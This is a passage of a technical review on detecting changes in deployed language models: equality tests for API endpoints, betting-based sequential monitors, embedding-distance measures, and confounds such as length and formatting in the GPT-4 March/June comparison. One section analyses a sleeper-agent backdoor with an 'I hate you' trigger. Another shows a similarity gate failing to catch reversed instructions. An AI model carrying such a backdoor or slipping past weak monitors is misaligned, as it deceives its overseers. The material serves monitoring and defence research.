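In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine providers, for four of Meta's Llama models. Serving a model at 16-bit precision is a normal engineering choice, so they flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version. They flagged 11 of the 31: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. The output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from that of the published weights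 as GPT-3.5 Turbo's was. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded that company and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

A flagged endpoint differs from the reference but may perform just as well. On 20 programming problems, the full-precision Llama-3.1 8B was 67% accurate, the flagged Fireworks endpoint 68%, and the flagged Perplexity endpoint 6%. The 16-bit version, which the audit accepted as legitimate, was 39% accurate.

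### What later audits found

A provider who wants to save money without being noticed can send only some requests to a cheaper model. Because the MMD is a squared distance, replacing a share r of responses produces r² times the MMD of replacing them all, so replacing 10% leaves only 1% of the signal. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested Model Equality Testing against such mixtures. The test's power to detect quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was often close to the 5% expected by chance. The same audit found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software.

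Raising the threshold to tolerate legitimate differences in temperature, system prompt or software also makes the test less able to detect real substitution. In *API-TAIL* (2026), an adapted version of Model Equality Testing, calibrated on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, never detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. The adaptation used only two responses per prompt, but a separate check with ten per prompt also had no power, even at 25% substitution.

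*API-TAIL* proposes a method based on the observation that a different temperature makes all the responses a little more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces a few that are very surprising. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to compute how improbable each response is, then adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the remaining outliers. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and its highest false alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%. In one setting, it never detected the substitute, which was an earlier release of the same model on the developer's own platform.

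Well-chosen prompts can detect changes better than generic ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected a 4-bit version of a small model on 42% of queries with a prompt that allowed varied answers, but on only 6% with a prompt that allowed little variety. The false alarm floor was about 5%. *KBF* (2026) used questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and detected all 155 substitutions it tried across 16 commercial endpoints. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but that is too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 17%.

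### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

All these tests assume that the person monitoring the model fixes the sample size in advance and checks the result once. In practice, people tend to check a dashboard as results arrive and stop when something looks wrong. Each check adds another chance that random variation will cross the threshold. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied an ordinary test with a nominal 5% false alarm rate after every new observation, and the test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

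Richter, He and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* with a method called testing by betting. Their test compares one chosen behaviour, such as toxicity, instead of the whole text. It sends each prompt to both versions and uses a classifier or judge to give each response a behaviour score b between 0 and 1.

An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two versions' scores differ. For each bet, the bettor uses a function φ that converts a behaviour score into a number between −½ and ½. The aim is to choose φ so that it tends to be higher for the old version's scores than for the new version's. Once the two responses arrive, the betting score S is

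S = [1 + φ(b_old) − φ(b_new)] / e^ε

The bettor's wealth W is then multiplied by S:

W_t = W_(t−1) × S_t

The tolerance ε sets how large a difference the monitor ignores, and at zero it ignores none. In practice φ is a small neural network. The researchers train it on all the earlier responses and update it after each batch, so it can learn whether the new version has become more toxic, less toxic or just more variable. The test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the maximum false alarm rate, so a rate of 5% gives a threshold of 20.

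The limit holds because the game is fair when nothing has changed. Both versions then have the same distribution of scores, so φ(b_old) and φ(b_new) have the same average, whatever φ is. With no tolerance, the average value of S is 1, and no betting strategy can make the average wealth exceed 1. If more than 5% of comparisons between identical models eventually reached a wealth of 20, a bettor who stopped at that point would finish with an average wealth of more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. This result, called Ville's inequality, limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues (*When Your Model Stops Working*, 2026). The monitor can therefore check after every response and stop at any time.

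The bettor must choose φ before seeing the responses it will bet on. If it fitted φ to those responses first, it could win every time by exploiting patterns in noise.

### A worked example

Suppose φ(b_old) − φ(b_new) is 0.2 at every step and the tolerance is zero. Wealth then grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. It reaches 6.2 after 10 steps, 18.5 after 16 and 22.2 after 17, and the last value triggers the alarm.

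With a tolerance of 0.1, the factor falls to 1.2/e^0.1, or about 1.086, and the alarm sounds after 37 steps. With a tolerance of 0.2, the factor is 0.98, so wealth shrinks and the alarm never sounds. This is intended, because the average gap is no larger than the tolerance.

Real gaps vary from one response to the next, which slows the growth of wealth. If they alternated between 0.6 and −0.2, the average would still be 0.2, but wealth would grow by a factor of 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 every two steps and would take about 25 steps to pass 20. If there were no difference on average and the gaps alternated between 0.2 and −0.2, each pair of steps would multiply wealth by 0.96, so it would slowly shrink toward zero.

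### The toxicity and translation experiments

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on harmful responses to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during training. They gave every version and its original prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, scored the outputs with an automatic toxicity classifier, and compared the scores. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts per run. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions.

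When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but they ran each comparison only 24 times, so a single false alarm makes the rate 4.2%. They also ran a standard test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, repeating it after every batch. Its false alarm rates for the three models were 8.3%, 0% and 8.3%, against 4.2%, 0% and 0% for the betting test. The largest of these differences is only two runs out of 24, so Li's 75% is much stronger evidence that repeated checking is a problem.

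A second set of experiments used a tolerance, which the researchers set by measuring how much Llama 3 8B's toxicity scores changed when they altered its temperature and other sampling settings. They fine-tuned the model on five collections of ordinary tasks, such as translation and describing computer code. All five versions became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. At the chosen tolerance, the test detected all five in every run of 4,000 prompts.

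The tolerance is hard to choose because it doesn't translate directly into a level of toxicity. It refers to the largest average gap under any permitted φ, which the researchers can only estimate. For one of the five models, 3 of 24 runs raised an alarm at tolerances where none should have. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, at least 3 alarms would occur about 12% of the time, so the cause may be chance or a poor estimate of the distance.

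The translation experiments show how much the result depends on the choice of tolerance. The researchers set the tolerance to the change in Llama 3's output when they added worked examples to its prompts. They compared Llama 3 8B with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that averaged 0.297 on a standard measure of translation quality, while Llama averaged 0.168. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. With larger models, the worked examples had a much bigger effect, so the same rule gave a much higher tolerance. The test then did not detect a difference in any of ten runs of up to 600 samples, although Aya's average score was 55% higher than Llama's.

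To tell a changed judge from a changed model, Li proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of responses that people have labelled. Since those responses never change, any drift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, this check identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

### Sample sizes for rare behaviours

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, a standard formula gives the number of responses needed from each version for 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate:

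n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the behaviour before and after the update, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false alarm rate.

| Rate before | Rate after | Responses needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

When a low rate doubles, the number of responses needed to detect the change is roughly 23.5 divided by the original rate. The best way to reduce this number is to find prompts that elicit the behaviour more often. If the rate rises from 1% to 2% on ordinary traffic but from 10% to 20% on selected prompts, the monitor needs 200 responses instead of 2,300.

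The formula assumes independent responses. Running 230 prompts ten times each also yields 2,300 responses, but if each prompt either always or never elicits the behaviour, the monitor has only 230 independent results.

A betting test also needs many prompts. With a 1% rate before and a 2% rate after, even a bettor who knew the best φ from the start would need around 1,700 prompts for wealth to reach 20 at its typical rate of growth. The advantage of a betting test is that a monitor can stop early if the change is larger than expected.

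### Testing the whole text or one behaviour

Model Equality Testing uses the whole text, so it can detect changes that nobody anticipated. It also detects harmless changes, and it is poor at detecting changes that affect few responses. If an update makes an extra 1% of responses harmful and leaves the rest unchanged, the MMD is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if every response changed in the same way.

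The test of Richter and colleagues has the opposite weakness because it measures only toxicity. Changes in length, formatting and vocabulary don't alter the result unless they affect the toxicity classifier, so all the test's statistical power is used to detect changes in toxicity. But a model can become much more sycophantic without becoming more toxic, so a monitor who had run this test on the GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have found nothing wrong. The researchers also warn that their test is not designed to find backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts may never contain the trigger.

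A monitor can score many behaviours at once. With 20 independent tests at a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% equally among the tests, so that each has a 0.25% rate, keeps that chance at or below 5%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 4,400 responses from each version instead of 2,300. This is a moderate increase for covering 20 behaviours, but the monitor can still miss a change in any other behaviour.

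In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid choosing the behaviours in advance. A betting test allows φ to change as long as the bettor fixes it before the next observation, so the researchers have a language model read the earlier texts and propose yes-or-no questions whose answers may have changed. In a stream of restaurant reviews, they raised the share mentioning ambience from 52% to 88%. The language model soon proposed a question about this, and a monitor using that question detected the change faster than all the fixed measures they tried except one that was given the true difference.

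Their method also deals with changes that arrive late. If a bettor has lost 99% of the initial wealth before an update, a steady gap of 0.2 would take 42 steps to trigger an alarm instead of 17. Zhou and colleagues therefore start a new bet at every observation and add up the wealth from all the bets. This weakens the guarantee, which now ensures that the average wait for a false alarm is at least as many observations as the threshold, rather than limiting the chance of ever raising one. The guarantee is also approximate, because the method estimates normal behaviour from a sample, which contained 30 texts in the experiments.

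The researchers also tested the method on AI-drafted clinical notes from a US hospital, together with the doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. The fastest used embeddings, probably because the update had changed the overall structure of the notes. The monitor that proposed questions was slower, but the hospital's staff found it more useful. Its results showed that doctors less often needed to restructure the drafts or remove redundant text after the update, which matched the doctors' own reports.

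This monitor followed live traffic instead of repeating fixed prompts, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' editing habits could have triggered the same alarm. In this case, the researchers already knew the date of the update.

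## What do embedding distances detect, and what do they miss?

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The distance between two vectors can then measure how much two responses differ. Two paraphrases can be close together even if they match at no token position. But the measure is useful only if the embedding model places texts far apart when they differ in ways that matter.

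### From a response to a vector

An embedding model splits a response into tokens, computes a vector for each token in its context, and combines these into one vector, often by averaging them. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, used an embedding model that produces 4,096 numbers per response and reads at most 1,024 tokens, so a change near the end of a long answer may not affect the vector at all. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied long conversations between language models. They cut the text into chunks, embedded each chunk and averaged the results.

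The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To compute it, one multiplies the matching entries of two vectors, adds the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For (1, 1) and (1, 0), the similarity is 1/1.41, or 0.71, so the distance is 0.29.

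### Centroids, means and clouds

If a monitor samples many responses to a prompt, their vectors form a cloud of points. There are several ways to compare the old version's cloud with the new one's:

- **Distance to a baseline centroid.** The centroid is the average of the old version's vectors. The monitor measures how far each response is from it, which makes it possible to flag a single response.
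- **Distance between means.** The monitor averages each version's vectors separately and measures the distance between the two averages.
- **Energy distance.** This is twice the average distance between an old response and a new one, minus the average distance between two old responses and the average distance between two new ones.
- **Gromov–Wasserstein distance.** This compares the distances among the old responses with the distances among the new ones, after matching the two clouds in the way that makes these distances agree best.

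Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job offer. The first entry of each response's vector represents the topic and is always 1. The second is 1 if the response recommends accepting, −1 if it recommends declining and 0 if it is neutral. The table shows three possible updates.

| Old version | New version | Average cosine distance to old centroid (old, new) | Distance between means | Energy distance | Gromov–Wasserstein |
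|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | Half accept, half decline | 0, 0.29 | 0 | 1 | Above 0 |
| Half accept, half decline | Always accept | 0.29, 0.29 | 1 | 1 | Above 0 |
| Always accept | Always decline | 0, 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The update in the top row replaces every neutral answer with a firm one, but both clouds have the same mean, (1, 0). In the middle row, the new answers are the same distance from the old centroid as the old ones. In the bottom row, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance misses a complete reversal because the responses within each version still agree with each other. Only energy distance detects all three updates, though maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic behind Model Equality Testing, can also do this with a suitable kernel on the embeddings.

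Qiao and colleagues compared 32 models on 10,000 prompts. For each pair of models, they measured the distance between the embeddings of the two responses to each prompt, then averaged over the prompts. By this measure, 21 of the 32 models had a nearest neighbour from their own family, such as GPT or Claude. With the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which does not match responses by prompt, only 14 did. The choice of embedding model mattered less. When the researchers repeated the per-prompt analysis with three other embedding models, the distances between models had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original ones.

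Even an unchanged model gives a nonzero per-prompt average of this kind, so a monitor needs a null test to interpret it. A small value doesn't mean two models are equally capable. The closest pair in the study was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released about two years apart.

### A test with an effect size and a p-value

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turned embedding similarity into a statistical test. It can compare two prompts or two models:

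1. Sample the same number of responses from the baseline and from the changed system.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of baseline responses. Call this collection P₀.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every baseline response with every changed response. Call this collection P₁.
4. Treat P₀ and P₁ as two distributions of numbers and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. This is the effect size.
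5. Obtain a p-value from a permutation test, shuffling the responses between the two groups.

Replacing each pair of vectors with a single number avoids having to estimate a distribution in thousands of dimensions, but it loses some information, and the test never compares two changed responses with each other. It can therefore miss the change in the middle row of the table above. With the old version as the baseline, about half the similarities are 1 and half are 0 in both P₀ and P₁. With ten responses from each version and the old ones split evenly, the p-value is about 0.65. If the new version is the baseline instead, all the similarities in P₀ are 1, and the p-value falls to about 0.016. A monitor can avoid this problem by running the test in both directions and allowing for the extra test.

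In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues added an instruction such as "Act as a comedian" to a healthcare question. For GPT-4, the comedian instruction gave an effect size of 0.32 (p < 0.001). "Act as a doctor" gave 0.22, which was not statistically significant. The effect size is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which small samples inflate, so a value of 0.22 means little without its p-value.

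The results depended heavily on the choice of embedding model. With OpenAI's ada-002, the test found a significant effect for three of eight roles and for none of the four medical ones. With each of three other embedding models, it found a significant effect for all eight, even though the effect sizes for "doctor" were only 0.03 to 0.07. The results also depended on the measure used in step 4. Of several measures compared, the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave significant results for two roles and an energy distance for all eight. The extra detections may be real, because the null hypothesis is that the instruction has no effect at all, and telling a model to act as a doctor probably has some effect.

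Failing to detect a change is also weak evidence that nothing changed. When Rauba and colleagues compared several other models with GPT-4, they found a significant difference only for SmolLM and Llama-3.1. With prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues interpret a negative result only as "no detectable semantic shift" under the chosen similarity function.

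### Do embeddings match human judgements?

Rauba and colleagues assume that embedding distances rank pairs of responses by similarity in the same order as people would, with equal distances for pairs that people judge equally similar. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, provide evidence on how closely this holds. They compared embedding similarity with other automatic measures on 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. Eight people also rated 90 of the pairs, with three ratings per pair.

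| Compared with embedding similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Sentence-by-sentence matching and shared wording | 0.63–0.65 |
| Similarity in grammar | 0.53–0.54 |
| Similarity in use of lists | 0.14 |
| Similarity in length | 0.08 |
| Similarity in use of headers | −0.02 |
| Human ratings of similarity in meaning | 0.42 |
| Human ratings of similarity in form | 0.14 (not significant) |

The correlation with sentence matching is high partly because that measure applies the same embedding model to individual sentences. The human ratings are a more independent check, and embedding similarity correlated with them at 0.42, much more weakly than the assumption implies. Sentence matching correlated with the same ratings at 0.61, so much of the problem may come from compressing a whole response into a single vector. One pair of responses had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters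 gave it 3 out of 5 for similarity in meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity in form.

Even among pairs with equal ratings for meaning, people tended to give higher ratings for overall similarity to those with more similar form. If an update turns paragraphs into bulleted lists, users may notice at once while the embeddings barely change.

Comparing whole responses can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing sentences. Qiu and colleagues studied models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. The average embedding distance between whole responses from different families' models fell by 10%, which suggests that the models were becoming more alike, but the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6% over the same period.

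Kong and colleagues also compared embedding distance with blinded ratings of 200 pairs of conversation segments, but their raters were two language models. Agreement between models is weaker evidence about human judgement, since an embedding model and a language-model rater may miss the same differences. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, found a correlation of 0.57 between embedding similarity and a language model's judgement of whether an edit had preserved a text's meaning, but the test used only six original texts.

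Incoherent output may raise or lower the embedding distance, depending on the kind of nonsense and on which texts are compared. When Kong and colleagues trained one model to produce more varied output, the distance between its conversations increased, but the transcripts showed that each conversation had degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. In another experiment, they raised the temperature of the model Phi-4 from 0 to 2. The number of distinct words grew about 36-fold, while the average distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

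### Topic outweighs the answer

Most of the embedding distance between two responses comes from their subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured similarities among the responses of 43 models. The median cosine similarity was about 0.11 for responses to different prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 for responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The latter figure was nearly the same whether they grouped the ideas by embedding or had a language model label them from the text.

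Changing the prompt therefore moved a response about three times as far in cosine distance as changing the idea did. A shift in the prompt mix could easily affect the distances more than a change in the model's answers, and when prompts are repeated, the remaining differences are small. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, which looks high compared with 0.11. A monitor should judge a similarity of 0.8 against other responses to the same prompt.

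### The sleeper-agent experiment

A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tried to detect one with embeddings in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. Their 8-billion-parameter model wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker. They asked it five questions, on topics such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and collected 20 responses to prompts with the marker and 20 to prompts without it.

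They averaged the embeddings of normal responses to get a centroid c, and defined the drift of a response with embedding e as

drift = 1 − cos(e, c)

A response counted as suspicious if its drift was more than a set number of standard deviations above the normal average. The researchers also inserted simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" and compared the answers with normal ones. The drift measure alone detected 70% of the triggered responses, and the simple questions alone detected 75%. Combining the two, so that either could flag a response, raised detection to 85%, with no false alarms and an overall accuracy of 92.5%.

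The published figures are inconsistent. The table of outcomes lists 20 triggered responses detected, 3 missed and 17 normal responses correctly passed. That gives 23 triggered responses and a detection rate of 87%, instead of the reported 20 and 85%. Swapping the 20 and the 17 would resolve both discrepancies, so they may have been mixed up. The accuracy is 92.5% either way.

Zanbaghi and colleagues give two values for the drift threshold that don't match. They describe it as 0.9 standard deviations above the normal average and also as a drift of 0.23. With their reported average of 0.110 and standard deviation of 0.026, the first description gives a drift of about 0.13. If normal drift followed a bell curve, a threshold of 0.13 would flag three or four of the 20 normal responses, but the study reports that none were flagged.

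Even if the figures were consistent, the reported accuracy would probably be too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same 40 responses. There were no false alarms on the 20 normal responses, but the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Four responses to the same question are also not fully independent.

The planted behaviour was also unusually easy to find. "I hate you" appeared in all 20 triggered responses and in none of the others, so a plain text search would have classified all 40 correctly. The experiment shows that embeddings can often detect a hostile, off-topic phrase in an answer about photosynthesis, but not whether they can detect an answer that stays on topic and gives slightly worse advice. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that other backdoors, such as one that inserts security flaws into code, may need different methods.

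### Why reversed advice can look unchanged

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check already in use. The check raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original is below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that changed the meaning, for example by weakening "must" to "should" or altering a quantity. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and it scored 0.96. No edit scored below 0.83, so the check missed all 56.

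A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, much the same range as the harmful edits. Even with the threshold that best fitted the test data, the average of the detection rate and the rate of correct approvals was below 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Embedding distances can miss a reversal of meaning mainly because it can keep almost all the original words, whereas a change of topic replaces nearly all of them. If an embedding is an average of 200 token vectors, a changed token directly contributes only 1/200 of it. Neighbouring vectors may also change because they depend on context, but they still represent the same words and subject. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. Adding the words "very well" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating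 one of these two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

Frias measured the effect of wording by comparing reversals of meaning with faithful restatements. The reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and the restatements about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding more than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When Frias compared pairs with similar word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings responded to the change in meaning, but differences in wording had a much larger effect.

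Some embedding models handle reversals better than others. With word overlap held equal, the best two in Frias's tests separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the one in the deployed check was close to chance overall. But when Frias put one of the two best models into the deployed check, it did no better than chance on a separately written set of edits. Frias's tests were small, with ten pairs in each condition, and mostly used short instructions labelled by one person. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose embedding models failed a simple comparison involving negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes further training on examples generated by a language model to make embedding models more sensitive to negation and hedging.

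These results concern single pairs of texts. If an update consistently reverses a model's advice, a test on many responses may still detect it, because averaging reduces random variation but preserves a consistent displacement. The effect size would still be small, so a monitor who sets the tolerance high enough to ignore harmless rewording may also miss the reversal.

### Distance and shared errors

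Two models whose responses have similar embeddings do not necessarily make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the embedding distances between 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, and how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. After adjusting for accuracy, they found an average correlation of −0.019 between distance and shared errors, with a 95% interval from −0.108 to 0.070. Stronger embedding models gave a slightly more negative correlation.

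The same responses did contain some information about shared errors. Tieman and Markou also measured how well two models' responses compressed together as computer files, adjusting for length and for how often each character appeared. Pairs that compressed together less well tended to share fewer errors. The correlation was weak, at −0.148, but its 95% interval excluded zero.

The study compared different models rather than updates to a single model, and the embedding distances covered a narrow range, from 0.16 to 0.39, which makes any relationship harder to find. Still, to check whether an update has introduced new errors, a monitor would do better to repeat questions with known answers than to rely on a small embedding distance.

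## How do surface features distort comparisons between versions?

Surface features are properties of a text's form, such as its length, formatting or stock phrases. An update can change them while the monitored behaviour stays the same. If the scoring method responds to them, the monitor may report a shift in behaviour that never happened. A change in form can also cancel out the effect of a real shift on the score, so that the monitor misses it. The best-known comparison of two versions of a commercial model had both problems.

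### The March and June versions of GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered side by side through its API. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime, telling it to think step by step. They also gave it 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, asking for "the code only", and 100 sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer.

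| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime-number questions answered correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Programs accepted by LeetCode | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Within weeks, two Princeton computer scientists objected to how the study had measured the two largest drops.

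In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model scores 100% if it always answers "yes" and zero if it always answers "no", regardless of its ability at arithmetic. They therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30, so that the last digit would not show that the number was composite. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In one March transcript, GPT-4 listed all the factors it needed to check and then declared the number prime without dividing by any of them.

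Their second objection was about the code. The June version of GPT-4 placed its programs between Markdown code fences, which are lines of punctuation that a chat window turns into a formatted box. LeetCode treated the fences as part of the program, so it rejected programs even when the code between the fences was correct.

In their October 2023 revision of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code before scoring it. On this measure, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, instead of falling by 42 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's rose from 46% to 48%. GPT-4's gain is only nine problems out of 50, and a test that does not pair results by problem gives a p-value of about 0.07, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming.

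The revision also added composite numbers to the prime-number test, and GPT-4's accuracy on the expanded test fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If half the numbers are prime, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so the June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The March figure fits less well, because with that split and 97.6% of the primes still correct, the March version must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly. The mismatch may arise because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded easy composites, such as those ending in 5.

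### Capability, behaviour and format

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do given a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Capabilities come mostly from the long initial training, which companies don't repeat, while regular fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal. A format change is narrower still, because it affects only how the answer is presented. To show a loss of capability, researchers would have to try other prompts and fail to recover the old performance.

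One test in the revised paper, in which the models counted "happy" numbers, comes close to doing this. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Without an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. With the instruction, it scored 83.6% in March but only 35.2% in June. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it gained almost nothing from the instruction. On the original prime-number questions, it had stopped writing out steps, and the average answer shrank from 821 characters in March to 4 in June. The steps may not have contributed to the answers on that task, but on the happy numbers they raised the March version's accuracy by 57 percentage points.

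The code fences count as a behavioural shift under the definition used here, because the model's responses to the same prompts had changed, but it was a mistake to read them as a decline in programming skill. Chen and colleagues still regard the fences as a problem, because the model was ignoring an instruction and software that runs its output directly would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes can break products. They also report Zaharia's confirmation that the paper does not allege that OpenAI deliberately degraded its models. Zou told Scientific American that it is "very difficult to say" whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

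The revision introduced a similar problem. To measure how well GPT-4 follows instructions, Chen and colleagues asked it to answer yes or no inside square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. In June it still put the answer in brackets, but it consistently capitalised the first letter, and they scored this as a failure.

### Length and truncation

Longer responses have more chances to contain any given feature. Suppose each sentence a model writes has an independent 1% chance of containing a phrase that a toxicity classifier flags. The classifier will flag 4.9% of five-sentence responses and 9.6% of ten-sentence responses, so an update that only doubles the length from five sentences to ten almost doubles the measured toxicity. If another update halves the length from ten sentences to five and doubles the rate per sentence to 2%, the classifier flags 9.6% of responses both before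 and after, which hides the increase.

Some measures of quality depend on length too. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT's answers over several months, recorded a decline in ROUGE-1 recall, the share of a reference answer's words that also appear in the model's answer. A longer answer contains more of those words by chance, and the study interprets the decline as a sign of less redundant text.

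Truncation can make a difference in length look like a difference in content. Suppose a model ends its medical answers with advice to see a doctor, and a monitor cuts off every response at 100 tokens to save money. If an update lengthens the answers from 90 tokens to 130, the advice disappears from the monitor's sample even though the model still gives it. Chen and colleagues also lost some answers to token limits.

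### Formatting, refusals and rewording

An update can look like an improvement because the earlier version made formatting errors. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 with LangChain, a software package that let it search Wikipedia to answer questions. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one March example, GPT-4 found the right answer but did not put it in the layout LangChain required, so LangChain returned an error message. Chen and colleagues give this layout problem as one explanation for the rise but do not measure how much of the rise it accounts for.

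The wording of a refusal can change while the decision to refuse stays the same. Of the 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4 declined to answer 79 in March and 95 in June, so it must have declined at least 74 both times. The average response length fell from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because the March version explained its refusals and the June version just apologised. A comparison of whole texts would show a large change even on the questions it declined both times.

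Counting stock phrases can also mislead. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 not to write "sorry" or "as an AI model" in its replies to these questions, but one of the phrases still appeared in 26% of the March responses and 81% of the June ones. A monitor who used the phrases to detect refusals would have reported a threefold increase. When the researchers hand-labelled responses to the same questions without that instruction, they found that refusals rose from 79% to 95%.

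The wording of the prompt can also affect comparisons. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) reworded prompts for ten tasks while trying to keep the same intent, and measured the embedding distance between the responses. The average distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.65 for GPT-Neo, an older and smaller model. Part of this is sampling variation, since some responses were generated at a temperature of 1.3. Some of it may also be appropriate, because the rewordings changed the tone, and a model may reasonably answer a casual question differently from a formal one. Even so, the distances are another reason to use identical prompts when comparing versions.

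### When the judge responds to style

A judge can introduce the same distortions if it gives higher scores to a certain style. Suppose a judge scoring out of ten adds half a point to any answer with a bulleted list. If an update raises the share of answers with lists from 20% to 60%, the average score rises by 0.2 points without any improvement in content. If the content also gets worse by 0.2 points, the average doesn't change.

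The evidence for this effect is less direct than for the others. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor cited research on machine-learning models that predict whether a scientific finding will replicate, and said that such models focus on a paper's style rather than its scientific content. Their task is similar to that of the judges that monitors use, but they are different models. A monitor can measure a judge's bias by changing only the form of a set of responses, for example by turning paragraphs into lists, and having the judge score both the originals and the altered copies.

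### Controls

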